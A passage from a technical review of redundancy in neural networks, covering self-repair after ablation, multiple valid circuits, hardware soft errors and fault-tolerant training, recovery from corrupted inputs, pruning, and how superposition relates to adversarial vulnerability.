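The balance also changed with model size, with larger models recovering less of the loss. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models at the same initial loss of 0.5 logits. The smallest, with 410 million parameters, restored about 0.55, slightly more than it had lost. The largest, with 12 billion, still had a loss of about 0.38. Part of the reason is that copy-suppression heads normally subtract 1.1 logits in the small model but only 0.2 in the large one, so the small model has more suppression to release. Other attention heads also compensated less in the larger models. In a separate comparison, their response offset about 80% of the loss that remained after this release in the smallest model and 9% in the largest. The OPT family of models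 showed the same overall trend.

This is hard to reconcile with the 70% that *The Hydra Effect* found in a 7-billion-parameter model. However, the two studies removed different components (whole layers in one, selected heads in the other), used different tasks and tested differently trained models, so both results could be correct. If repair does fade with size, ablation should describe large models more accurately than small ones, and large models should lose more performance when a component is removed. Both changes fit the proposed trade-off. It is unknown whether the trend continues in today's far larger commercial models.

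Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and argue that the network doesn't recruit anything when it loses a component. On their view, the compensating components respond to the removed signal in the same way all the time, and ablation only makes this visible. They tested the idea on four models that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried about half of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in those neurons gradually, from its normal strength ($\lambda = 1$) through no signal (0) to the signal of the opposite statement (−1), and measured what each later component contributed. They found that the contribution roughly followed a straight line:

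$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

If a component responded only to a severe loss of signal, its contribution would stay flat and then jump. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, so those components contributed more as the signal weakened. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the experiment could reach showed the same pattern, all with negative slopes. Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the response they checked.

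The straight line is good evidence against an emergency switch, but it doesn't rule out backups. Gong and colleagues found that the backups contributed more with each name mover removed, and a backup that does more as the primary component does less also has a negative slope. The two accounts differ over what the components do in the intact model. Many of those in the true-or-false task opposed the verdict until the signal weakened, which looks like erasure. The eight backups in GPT-2 small, taken together, were already helping in the intact model. Ahmad and colleagues also selected components for writing words related to truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 is weak evidence about networks in general.

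If this account held more widely, editors could use it to list the likely compensators before making a change. The strength of a component's response correlated at 0.73 with how closely its input weights aligned with the output of the main neurons, and editors can calculate this alignment without running the model. However, the alignment predicted a component's ordinary effect about equally well, so it may simply identify components that matter in general.

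### Why would a network repair damage that it never meets?

A deployed model never runs with an attention layer missing, so the ability to cope with that loss looks like a waste of parameters, as *The Hydra Effect* points out.

"Interpretability in the Wild", which reported the backups in GPT-2 small, suggested that dropout might have caused them. But the Chinchilla model trained without dropout also showed self-repair, so dropout isn't necessary for it. Dropout might still make self-repair stronger. Testing that would require comparing otherwise identical models trained with and without dropout.

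*The Hydra Effect* suggests a substitute, "natural dropout", as a conjecture. If training occasionally breaks a component by accident, a network that can compensate will lose less performance while the component recovers, and training may favour such networks. The conjecture would gain some support if researchers observed components breaking during training and found that backups tended to appear afterwards.

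Rushing and Nanda prefer the iterative inference hypothesis, in which the residual stream holds a draft of the final answer and each layer improves it. For example, several heads can copy a name. The first to detect that a name is needed copies it and leaves a signal that this has been done, which makes later heads copy less. If an experimenter removes the first head, the name is still needed, so a later head copies it. Self-repair would then be a side effect of how the model normally divides up work.

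There is some evidence for this. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the same input that the name movers receive, the backups started copying names. Rushing and Nanda also found a head in GPT-2 Medium whose contribution fell when they added its own earlier output to its input, as if that output signaled that the work was finished. On other kinds of text, the backup heads copy names without any ablation. This last finding removes much of the puzzle, because it shows that the backups are degenerate parts with work of their own, so their parameters aren't wasted.

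Some tasks may be too basic or too complex for several layers to share, which would count against iterative inference. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that two common types of head weren't repaired: heads that look at the previous token, and induction heads, which continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Gong and colleagues have since found some repair after removing induction heads, so these may not be a clear exception. Iterative inference could still be right about copying names but not about many other tasks.

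Gupta and colleagues suggest that suppression exists to correct an overshoot in the model's preference for the right name, and that the repair it provides after an ablation is incidental. In the four smaller Pythia models, this preference built up across layers past its final value and then came down, but in the two largest it didn't overshoot. Overshoot and suppression also tended to rise and fall together during training, which is consistent with the idea but doesn't show that one causes the other.

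The effects called self-repair therefore need not share a single cause. Rescaling follows from the architecture, and erasure probably helps keep the intact model's predictions in proportion. Neither explains why several heads learn overlapping functions. Iterative inference is the best available explanation, but it is far from established.

The puzzle's premise is also slightly too strong, because people often round a model's weights to save memory, which damages every component a little. When Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten heads in the smallest Pythia model, using a deliberately poor method, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits but the output fell by only 0.54. Rounding happens after training, so it can't explain why self-repair developed, but it does show that self-repair has a use. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) is about corrupted inputs, and whether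 self-repair also helps with those is a separate question.

### If another circuit would do as well

Backups are a problem for explanations because they allow more than one circuit to produce the same behaviour. Much of the research on circuits assumes there is only one. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) challenges this with two sub-networks for the task with Mary and John. Both perform it perfectly, but of all the parts that appear in either, only 4.1% appear in both.

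In a very small network, researchers can count every alternative. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR without error. They tried to describe each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, and found an average of 535.8 consistent descriptions per circuit. Enlarging the hidden layers from two neurons each to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training the network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks.

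Eighty-five circuits in a network with six hidden neurons must overlap heavily, and many may differ by only a few connections. The experiment also tested only whether each circuit was sufficient to reproduce the behaviour, not whether the full network relies on it. Still, it shows that reproducing a behaviour, even perfectly, doesn't single out a mechanism. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may be different, but argue that someone would have to show why the problem should go away. The problem persisted in a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

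Having several circuits is not the same as having backups, though. Suppose that damage runs from 0 (none) to 1 (the behaviour is gone), and that two parts, A and B, are involved:

| How A and B are related | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Joint damage compared with the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | More than the sum |
| Each contributes half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Equal to the sum |
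| Both are needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | Half the sum |

The name movers and their backups, at 1.9 times the sum, lie between the first two rows. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports a result between the last two rows for Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. Ablating two related features together had 74% of the sum of their separate effects, and ablating three had 59%. Only 7 of 5,000 three-feature measurements showed a joint effect larger than the sum.

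Kendiukhov interprets the features as carrying overlapping information, so that removing the third has little further effect once the first two are gone. This can reasonably be called "redundancy", but it differs from the kind that protects a network, where removing features together would do more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. The results look more like features that work in sequence or whose effects reach a ceiling. They are also about changes in the model's internal features, so they don't show how well its predictions would survive the loss of one.

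*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes another case that is easy to mistake for redundancy. Yavuz asked three small language models two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The intermediate step is Simba, and the answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz overwrote 12 chosen neurons with their values from the simpler question, in this case "Who is the main character of *The Lion King*?" The models then usually gave the intermediate step, "Simba", instead of "Scar". Overwriting 12 random neurons never had this effect.

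Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. The whole group was rarely necessary. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the model's preference had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. Among the questions on which the full group worked, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preference on 3 of 10 in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B.

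But if overwriting either subset is enough to change the answer, neither is a backup for the other. A backup would have kept the answer at "Scar" until both subsets were overwritten. The separate subsets Yavuz found give an editor a choice of places to intervene, but they also make the network more fragile. They were more common when the model's original preference was weak (13 of 15 questions) than when it was strong (4 of 13). Yavuz chose the dividing line between weak and strong after seeing some of the results, and the study covers at most 11 questions per model, so this pattern is tentative and needs further testing.

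A second experiment by Yavuz shows how zero ablation can mislead. In a multiple-choice test on capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the right answer's margin by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with their values from other questions also had almost no effect. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed for any answer, and they showed no sign of carrying information about a particular capital. The usual comparison with random neurons would have counted them as part of a circuit for recalling capitals.

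Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough, even if it isn't unique, when it lets people predict or control the network. That seems right for predicting behaviour in ordinary use, where any circuit that reproduces the behaviour will do. It also works for some kinds of control, since someone who only wants to change an answer may be able to edit the network at any of several sites.

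The pragmatic view leads to a different conclusion when the aim is to delete a capability. Two circuits that predict the intact model's behavior equally well can lead to opposite predictions about what happens after one of them is disabled. Removing every part of the first sub-network in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* would leave nearly all of the second in place, so the deletion would fail if the second can still work inside the damaged model. An explanation meant to guide deletion therefore has to cover which components will respond once the main ones are gone, and researchers can find that out only by removing the main ones.

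## Does redundancy protect against noise and hardware faults?

Redundancy protects a network fairly well when a fault disables a component, but poorly when a fault makes a component produce a huge wrong value. Most ablation experiments test only the first case, because they replace a component's output with zero or an ordinary value. A hardware fault can cause either problem, depending largely on which bit of a number it corrupts. Noisy inputs are different because a damaged prompt may contain enough repeated information for the network to recover without redundant components.

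### What a flipped bit does

A cosmic ray, an ageing transistor or a low supply voltage can flip a bit in memory or in the middle of a calculation. Engineers call this a soft error because it leaves the hardware itself undamaged. In float16, a common 16-bit format for weights, one bit holds the sign, five hold an exponent $e$ and ten hold a fraction $f$. The value is normally

$$\pm\left(1+\frac{f}{1024}\right)2^{\,e-15}$$

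In float16, flipping the lowest bit of the fraction changes the value by at most 0.1%. Flipping the top bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the value by 65,536, so a weight of 0.02 becomes about 1,311. In bfloat16 and float32, which have eight exponent bits, the same flip turns 0.02 into about $7\times10^{36}$. Eight-bit integers are much safer. If they represent weights between −0.1 and 0.1, the worst flip turns 0.02 into about −0.08.

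In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) found the pattern this arithmetic predicts. They flipped single bits during float16 calculations in Phi-3.5-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model that normally answers 84.0% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. Flipping the top exponent bit reduced its accuracy to 62.8%, while flipping any other bit left it above 80%. Models recovered best with 8-bit integers, followed by float16, float32 and bfloat16.

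The effect of an error also depends on where it occurs. In *ReaLM*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that the matrices that produce the outputs of attention and MLP layers, and so write to the residual stream, were much more sensitive to errors than the rest. They attribute this to the normalisation step that follows. Suppose the stream has 4,096 entries of typical size 1, and a fault changes one of them to 1,311. Normalisation divides every entry by the typical size, which is now about 20, so the correct entries shrink to a twentieth of what they should be. This rescaling therefore makes a large error worse, although it softens the effect of removing a head.

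Huang and colleagues also found that the MLP output matrix was the part most vulnerable to faults. Faults in the last layer's output matrix reduced accuracy on the yes-or-no questions by 7 to 10 percentage points in three models. They attribute this to the matrix compressing a long vector into a shorter one, which concentrates the error. This explanation and the earlier one could both be right.

Studies agree less about which layers are most fragile. Huang and colleagues found that the last three or four layers were the most sensitive, and suggested that later layers partly correct earlier errors. Xie and colleagues found that early layers were more vulnerable. An early error passes through more layers, which could correct it or spread it, so which layers are most fragile may depend on the size and number of the errors.

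### How often do faults cause failures?

Huang and colleagues tested Phi-3.5-mini and two models of about 7 and 8.5 billion parameters on 13 tasks, with one flipped bit per trial and ten trials per input. Averaged over the three models, the largest loss was about 4 percentage points on multiple-choice tasks and 5 on tasks that required longer answers. On multiple-choice tasks, a calculation error did the most damage while the model was generating its first token, which is usually the answer, and almost none afterwards.

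Faults can also crash the program, and duplicate neurons can't help once the program that computes them has stopped. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the instructions that a graphics processor executes, in 4,000 runs on each of six models with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters. A single fault caused a crash or a changed output in 21.7% of runs, and eight faults did so in 85.6%. Flips in the low-order bits crashed about 17% of runs but silently changed the output in fewer than 1%. Most crashes came from problems such as invalid memory addresses.

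Real hardware differs enormously in how often it makes errors. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, list typical rates, which can be multiplied by the 112 billion bits in a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights:

| Hardware | Wrong bits, as a share of all bits | Expected flips in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre memory with error correction | $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-11}$ | 0.1 to 1 |
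| On-chip memory at normal voltage | $10^{-10}$ to $10^{-8}$ | 11 to 1,100 |
| On-chip memory at reduced voltage | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 1,100 to 11,000 |
| Hardware exposed to radiation | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 110,000 to 1.1 million |

Wen and colleagues injected errors at rates from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-4}$ into models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, repeating each setting ten times. At low rates, the models typically failed by producing fluent text with faulty reasoning. At higher rates, they also mixed languages or stopped early, and eventually they produced nonsense. The change was abrupt in code generation, where every corrupted answer was nonsense above a rate of $10^{-9}$. In a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights, that rate would flip about 112 bits, including about seven top exponent bits. A handful of enormous weights among billions may therefore be enough to cause the collapse.

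Larger models are not clearly more resistant to hardware faults. Within each of the three model families that Chai and colleagues tested, the larger model had fewer crashes and changed outputs for the same number of faults. But when they measured correct answers on six tasks, the larger model was more reliable in only 7 of 18 comparisons. These comparisons are weak evidence because the study used only one example or passage per task. Wen and colleagues found that some larger models began to fail at lower error rates than smaller ones. This may be partly because they used the same error rate per bit for every model, so a model with five times as many weights received five times as many bit flips.

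### Are backups absorbing the harmless faults?

Most single faults do no visible harm, but that is weak evidence of redundancy. Ten of the 16 bits in a float16 number belong to the fraction, and flipping one of them changes the value by at most half. Other faults hit weights that the model isn't using. Huang and colleagues tested a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks, called experts. Memory faults lowered its score on a science test by 0.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a related model that uses all its weights. They attribute the smaller drop to the fact that only 20–30% of the experts were active. This isn't evidence of redundancy, because the inactive experts weren't serving as backups.

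Experiments with random faults are also badly suited to detecting backups. If each fault has an independent 21.7% chance of causing trouble, the chance that eight faults cause trouble is

$$1-(1-0.217)^8 \approx 85.9\%$$

which is almost exactly what Chai and colleagues observed. This might seem to rule out backups, because redundant parts should do extra damage when they fail together. But eight random faults in a large model would hardly ever hit both a component and its backup. The result is what one would expect whether or not the model has backups.

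### When one weight is enough

Older research suggested that networks which generalise well spread their computation across many units. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared image classifiers that had learned real categories with classifiers that had memorised random labels. As they removed units, the memorising networks lost accuracy sooner. Units that responded mainly to one category, which were the easiest to interpret, were no more important than others.

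That finding is about averages, and a network can survive the loss of many random units while depending completely on one part. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed that removing one particular weight from a Llama model with 7 billion parameters reduced its accuracy to the level of guessing and made its text predictions worse by orders of magnitude. Deleting 1% of the weights at random would miss that weight 99% of the time. Tests that remove random parts can therefore overlook a critical weight and make the whole network look redundant.

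Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, looked for similar weak points by flipping random bits in OPT-125M, a small language model with its weights stored as 8-bit integers. In each trial, they flipped 0.03% of the bits in its main weight matrices, or about 200,000 bits. The model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) stayed below 100 in 474 of 500 trials. In the other 26 it rose above 100, reaching 6,442 in the worst case.

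When Liu and Chen traced representative failures, they found single flips that could cause a collapse alone. In the traced cases, the damaged weights all read from the same channel of the model's activations, number 706. An error of $\Delta w$ in a weight changes the output by

$$\Delta y = x\,\Delta w$$

where $x$ is the activation that the weight multiplies. Channel 706 reached about 6, while nearby channels mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2, so the same error did at least 30 times as much damage there.

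Liu and Chen make the network more robust without adding a backup. They mix the extreme channel with the others before the multiplication and change the weights to match, so the result is the same apart from rounding. A value of 6 spread evenly over 768 channels becomes about 0.2 in each. They saw no failures in 1,000 random-fault trials on the models they tested this way. Mixing makes each channel harder to interpret, but an analyst who knows the mixing rule can reverse it, so in this case the extra robustness to faults reduces interpretability only slightly.

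Attackers can also flip chosen bits on purpose, and they generally need far fewer flips than chance would.

### Training a model to expect faults

Ordinary training doesn't specifically prepare a model for hardware faults. In *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, an October preprint, McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026) studied what happens when a model encounters faults throughout training. They envisioned a low-voltage chip that would save energy but make more errors. The chip would check its running total after every four multiplications and, if the check failed, discard those four products. An error of any size would then leave only four products missing from the sum.

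McCourt and colleagues simulated this chip using 40,000 hours on ordinary graphics processors. They trained thousands of language models, in 16 sizes from 7.9 million to 930 million parameters, on web text. In the attention and MLP layers, they randomly set blocks of four numbers to zero with probability $p$, using 17 values of $p$ from 0 to 0.2. The zeroed blocks changed with every sequence, so a model couldn't learn to avoid particular broken parts. Other operations, including normalisation and the final conversion to logits, ran without faults.

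To measure the cost of tolerating faults, they asked how large an ordinary fault-free model would have to be to predict text equally well. If a fault-trained model has $N$ parameters and its fault-free equivalent has $\eta$, then $\eta/N$ is the fraction of useful capacity. For example, a model with 100 million parameters that does as well as an ordinary one with 60 million has a useful capacity of 60%. Within the range they tested, this fraction followed

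$$\ln\frac{\eta}{N} = -c_0 - c_1 n + c_2 n^2,\qquad n=\ln\frac{N}{N_0}$$

where $N_0$ is a fixed reference size and the other constants depend on the fault rate. With $c_2$ above zero, the curve is a valley. Useful capacity falls as models grow, reaches a minimum and then recovers.

The recovery is surprising because useful capacity should keep shrinking towards zero if larger models needed more and more copies of each value to stay reliable, as von Neumann's bundles of wires did. McCourt and colleagues infer that the models instead learn something like a "good" error-correcting code, in which redundancy takes up a fixed fraction of the system however large it gets. They conjecture that, below some threshold fault rate, useful capacity never falls to zero.

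The evidence for the recovery is good within the tested range but weak beyond it. The curve describes models with unlimited training data, so McCourt and colleagues had to estimate and subtract the effect of limited data. They trained the six largest sizes on at most 20 tokens per parameter, compared with up to 320 for the smaller ones, so the correction matters most where the recovery appears. They also assumed that faults don't change the best performance a model could ever reach. If faults worsen that limit, useful capacity could still collapse in very large models. They estimate that a convincing test would need about 100 million GPU-hours. Models trained at higher fault rates also needed more data to reach the same performance.

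McCourt and colleagues compared models with 50 million parameters that were trained with and without faults. The fault-trained models lost almost no capacity until the fault rate exceeded the one they had trained with. Models trained without faults did much worse, and more training data could even worsen their performance under faults. The researchers suggest that super weights are responsible, because earlier work had found that outsized features become more common as training goes on. Any backups that ordinary training produced were not enough to cope with faults spread throughout these networks.

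### Does fault tolerance mean redundant pathways?

McCourt and colleagues inferred the codes from performance and didn't look for them inside the models. Some redundancy seems unavoidable, as with dropout, but it doesn't have to consist of separate circuits.

Averaging could explain part of the effect. If a component adds up 128 equal blocks and each block has a 10% chance of disappearing, the total varies by about 3% around its average. With 512 blocks, it varies by about 1.5%. A wider model can therefore calculate more reliably within one circuit by spreading each sum over more weights. Fault training may also remove single points of failure by discouraging super weights, much as Liu and Chen's mixing does.

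A fault-tolerant model would be hard to edit if it had several complete circuits or a code that mixes unrelated quantities. If it instead has one circuit whose sums are spread over many weights, an editor may still be able to replace the whole circuit at once, although changing a few weights would have little effect. McCourt and colleagues have released their trained models, so other researchers could compare circuits in models of the same size trained with and without faults.

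### Recovering from a corrupted input

When an input is corrupted, every component works correctly but on bad information. *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, published in September 2026, studies how models handle such inputs. Its main experiments use a 10-layer transformer with attention heads but no MLP layers, trained only on clean sequences of numbers such as 2, 4, 6, 8. At test time, the experimenters replaced between 10% and 90% of the numbers and had the model predict the next number in the original sequence. The model still got half the answers right when 40% of the numbers were wrong.

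To find where the recovery happened, they copied activations from a run on the clean sequence into a run on the corrupted one. In the first layer, copying activations at the corrupted positions had about 20 times as much effect as copying them at the clean positions. By the fourth or fifth layer, the clean positions mattered more, and near the last layer almost all the effect came from the position where the model makes its prediction. Five pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters showed a similar shift on question-answering tasks.

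The recovery did not seem to depend on particular heads. The experimenters disabled four, six or all eight heads in one layer at a time by making them attend equally to every earlier position, and accuracy averaged over layers stayed close to normal. This result is weaker than it looks, because a disabled head could still pass on an average of the earlier positions, and averaging over layers could hide one layer that matters a great deal. Heads in other layers may also have compensated, since no test disabled heads in several layers at once. The experimenters didn't disable heads in the pretrained models.

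Another, simpler explanation is that the input itself is redundant. Corrupting 40% of a 100-number sequence at random leaves about 36 pairs of neighbouring numbers intact. If the sequence has a constant step, any one of those pairs reveals the rule. The experimenters also never changed the last number, so a model that has worked out the rule can still apply it. The pretrained models' most fragile task was finding an answer in a passage, where the necessary information may appear only once.

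Repetition in the input can even help with hardware faults. When Huang and colleagues increased the number of worked examples in Phi-3.5-mini's prompt from zero to ten, its accuracy on a science test under injected faults rose from 78.5% to 81.8%, while its accuracy without faults hardly changed. The network was the same, so the extra protection came from the prompt.

### Does pruning make networks more fragile?

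If spare weights protect a network from noisy inputs, then pruning (removing weights that seem unimportant) should make it more fragile. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) found evidence for this in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* Their pruned image classifiers had nearly the same overall accuracy as the originals, but did worse on unusual images and on images corrupted in ways such as noise or blur. The removed weights had therefore been helping the networks classify these images.

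In *A Winning Hand*, Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021) found that the effect of pruning on robustness to corrupted images depends on the method. Conventional methods, which train a full network and then gradually remove weights, tended to reduce robustness. But methods that look for a small network within the large one, starting from its early or initial weights, could produce pruned networks that were more robust than the full one. Robustness to noise therefore depends more on which weights remain and how the network learned to use them than on how many there are.

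Both studies are about image classifiers and predate today's language models. More recent evidence from *Spontaneous Context Restoration* also suggests that robustness depends on training. After further training on sequences with half their numbers corrupted, the 10-layer model tolerated 90% corruption, up from 40%, before its accuracy fell to half. Its accuracy on clean sequences fell only from 99.9% to 99.7%. Training with 90% corruption reduced clean accuracy to 60%. Similar training also helped an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, though the gains varied with the task and type of corruption.

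The 10-layer model's response to corruption also became more nearly linear, meaning that a simple calculation from its internal state predicted more accurately how a corrupted input would change the output. The network became more robust and, in this limited respect, more predictable. This counts against a general trade-off between robustness and interpretability, although predicting a response falls far short of finding a circuit.

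### Protection outside the network

Instead of relying on redundancy inside the model, engineers can protect against hardware faults with error-correcting memory, which stores extra check bits with the data and uses them to find and repair a flipped bit. Simple versions can fail when two bits flip in the same stored number. Huang and colleagues found that two flips in one weight lowered Phi-3.5-mini's average accuracy over 13 tasks to 61.9%, compared with 64.0% for one flip.

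Error-correcting memory can't catch a mistake that a processor makes in a calculation, but a checksum can. Suppose the model multiplies two matrices:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

The columns of the first matrix add up to 4 and 6. Multiplying (4, 6) by the second matrix gives (62, 72), which matches the column sums of the answer, as it should. If a fault changes the 22 in the answer to 86, the second column adds up to 136 instead of 72, so the computer repeats the calculation. This check would miss a weight that was already wrong in memory, because both sides of the comparison would use the same wrong weight. Error-correcting memory protects against that kind of fault, so it complements checksums.

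Full protection can require a lot of extra computation or hardware, but models tolerate some errors, so not every error needs correcting. Huang and colleagues applied checksums only to fragile matrices, which account for less than a third of the multiplication work, and estimated that this would prevent 80–90% of the accuracy loss. Xie and colleagues designed a circuit that ignores errors the model can tolerate and corrects only patterns likely to do harm. In their tests, it reduced the rise in perplexity from 18.54 to 0.29, while adding 1.4% to circuit area and 1.8% to power use.

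External protection also avoids most of the conflict with editing, because it allows deliberate changes to the weights and adds no second circuit to the model. The main reason to build fault tolerance into the network itself, and the one that motivates McCourt and colleagues, is that a chip allowed to make errors could use much less energy. External protection doesn't help with noisy inputs, because the hardware can process a misspelled prompt without error, and only the model can recover its meaning.

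## Does redundancy protect against adversarial inputs?

Duplication does little against adversarial inputs because exact copies fail on the same inputs, and parts that differ help only to the extent that they make different mistakes. An alternative hypothesis is that superposition, rather than a lack of redundancy, makes networks vulnerable. If a network's features overlap, an attacker can change one by changing others. If so, the network needs more room to separate its features more than it needs redundant parts, and making it more robust to attack might also make it easier to interpret.

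### Why copies make the same mistake

Suppose a detector adds up 10,000 pixel values, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and someone changes every pixel by 0.01. If the direction of each change is random, most of the changes cancel and the total typically moves by 0.01. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the directions so that all the changes push the total the same way, moving it by 1.

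Adding two identical detectors and averaging the results makes no difference, because all three totals move by 1. A majority vote also fails, because the three detectors cross their threshold together.

Now suppose that the three detectors identify the same object using unrelated patterns of weights. An attack designed for one of them hardly moves the totals of the other two. But an attacker who knows all three can push each pixel in the direction that shifts most of the totals the intended way. This moves each total by about 0.5, so degeneracy halves the damage in this example.

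Whether trained parts differ this much depends partly on their training data. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) measured how often an attack designed for one small network also worked on another. Each input held evidence for several categories. The network had to compress the input into fewer numbers than there were categories, then name the category with the most evidence. Attacks transferred 5% of the time when the evidence for different categories appeared independently, 33% when it came in linked pairs, and 98% when a single pattern governed which categories tended to appear together.

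This is likely because features that often appear together interfere with each other most when they overlap, so training keeps them apart. Strong correlations in the data leave only one good arrangement of the features, apart from rotations. Rotating it changes the network's weights, but Stevinson and colleagues prove that the best attack stays the same. Two parts can therefore have quite different weights and still fail on the same input.

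The experiment tested separate networks, not components within one network. But components within one network share their training data as well as their input, so there is little reason to expect them to be more independent than separate networks.

### How a push on one feature leaks into another

The superposition hypothesis starts from the way a network reads a feature. Each feature $i$ has a direction $v_i$ and an activation $a_i$. To read feature $j$, the network measures how far the layer's activity points along $v_j$, which gives

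$$r_j = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i)$$

The sum is interference from the other features. It disappears if all the directions are at right angles, which is impossible when there are more features than dimensions.

For example, suppose two of these features are "dog", with the direction (1, 0), and "brick wall", with the direction (0.6, 0.8). Their overlap, $v_j\cdot v_i$, is 0.6. If an attacker makes an image look slightly more like brick, raising the "brick wall" activation by 0.2, the layer's activity shifts by (0.12, 0.16). The reading for "dog" rises by 0.12, although the image looks no more like a dog.

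A leak of this size may be harmless because networks can learn to ignore readings below a threshold, as Gorton and Lewis (2025) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Natural inputs also activate few features at once, so leaks seldom add up. But an attacker can change many features together so that their leaks do add up. Suppose that 50 features each overlap with "dog" by 0.1, and that the attacker can change any feature by at most 0.05. Increasing "dog" directly raises its reading by 0.05, and increasing the other 50 features raises it by another 0.25. The total increase of 0.3 would exceed a threshold of 0.2.

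A second detector that reads the same direction in the same layer receives the same leak from overlapping features. A detector that reads a layer where features are arranged differently might not, and if its overlaps had the opposite sign, the two leaks would cancel. Duplication could also make the leaks worse by using up dimensions that would otherwise keep features apart.

Stevinson and colleagues tested the idea by removing the superposition. When they gave their small network as many internal dimensions as categories, 1,000 attempted attacks produced no adversarial examples. Any change large enough to alter the answer also altered which category had the most evidence. With fewer dimensions than categories, attacks worked, and a standard attack algorithm found almost exactly the changes predicted from the overlaps. The cosine similarity between the predicted changes and those the algorithm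 found was between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones.

The hypothesis explains less about image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers to sort small pictures into ten categories, compressing the networks' activity to between two and ten dimensions just before the final scores. They used the overlaps between categories to predict how an attack that made a network mistake one category for another, such as a truck for a car, would affect the scores of the other eight. The correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 with two dimensions but only 0.16 with ten, yet attacks still succeeded with ten. So overlap between categories is enough to cause the weakness but can't be the only cause. The two-dimensional networks were also poor classifiers, with 59% accuracy compared with 89% for the ten-dimensional ones.

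An attack on a circuit can also exploit a shortcut in the computation. Gao and colleagues used unmatched brackets to attack a circuit this way, and even fully separated features would not have prevented the attack.

### Does adversarial training reduce superposition?

If overlap causes the weakness, adversarial training (training a network on adversarial inputs) should reduce overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* suggested this link in 2022, and researchers have tested it in more detail since 2025, with conflicting results.

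Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to squeeze 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They varied how often each feature was present, because rarer features produce more superposition. Their measure was

$$\text{features per dimension} = \frac{\lVert W\rVert_F^2}{20}$$

where $\lVert W\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. A feature that the network represents has a weight vector of length about 1, so it adds about 1 to the sum. A network that represents 40 features scores about 2, and any score above 1 means superposition.

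Gorton and Lewis attacked each network with a change 10% as long as the average input, chosen to make the reconstruction as bad as possible. Networks with more features per dimension were generally more vulnerable. They then trained new networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. The new networks had fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable. In one comparison, features overlapped half as much on average in the robust network as in the ordinary one.

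Vulnerability seems to depend on how features are arranged as well as how many there are. It dipped when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Increasing one feature in such a pair lowers the reading of the other, which does little harm because the network discards negative readings. Robust networks were also often less vulnerable than their number of features per dimension would suggest.

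Gorton and Lewis also tested a realistic network, the image classifier ResNet18. They used versions trained on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, against attacks of four strengths, including zero. They couldn't measure superposition directly, so they trained sparse autoencoders on each version's activations and measured the reconstruction error, which was lower for more robust versions. They take this as evidence that those versions have less superposition, since more superposition should make reconstruction harder and they know of no other change that would explain the result. A strong attack on the classifier also raised the average number of active features in its last stage from 126 to 351, which is consistent with attacks working by activating many features at once.

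Reconstruction error is an indirect measure of overlap, though, because it would also fall if robust training simplified activations in some way unrelated to overlap.

Bereska and colleagues instead measured the number of effective features, as they had when studying dropout. They trained image classifiers of many sizes against attacks of increasing strength, on tasks with two, three, five or ten categories. Adversarial training did not always reduce superposition, since the number of effective features rose on tasks with two categories, to as much as twice its original level. The number generally fell on tasks with ten categories, by up to 60%.

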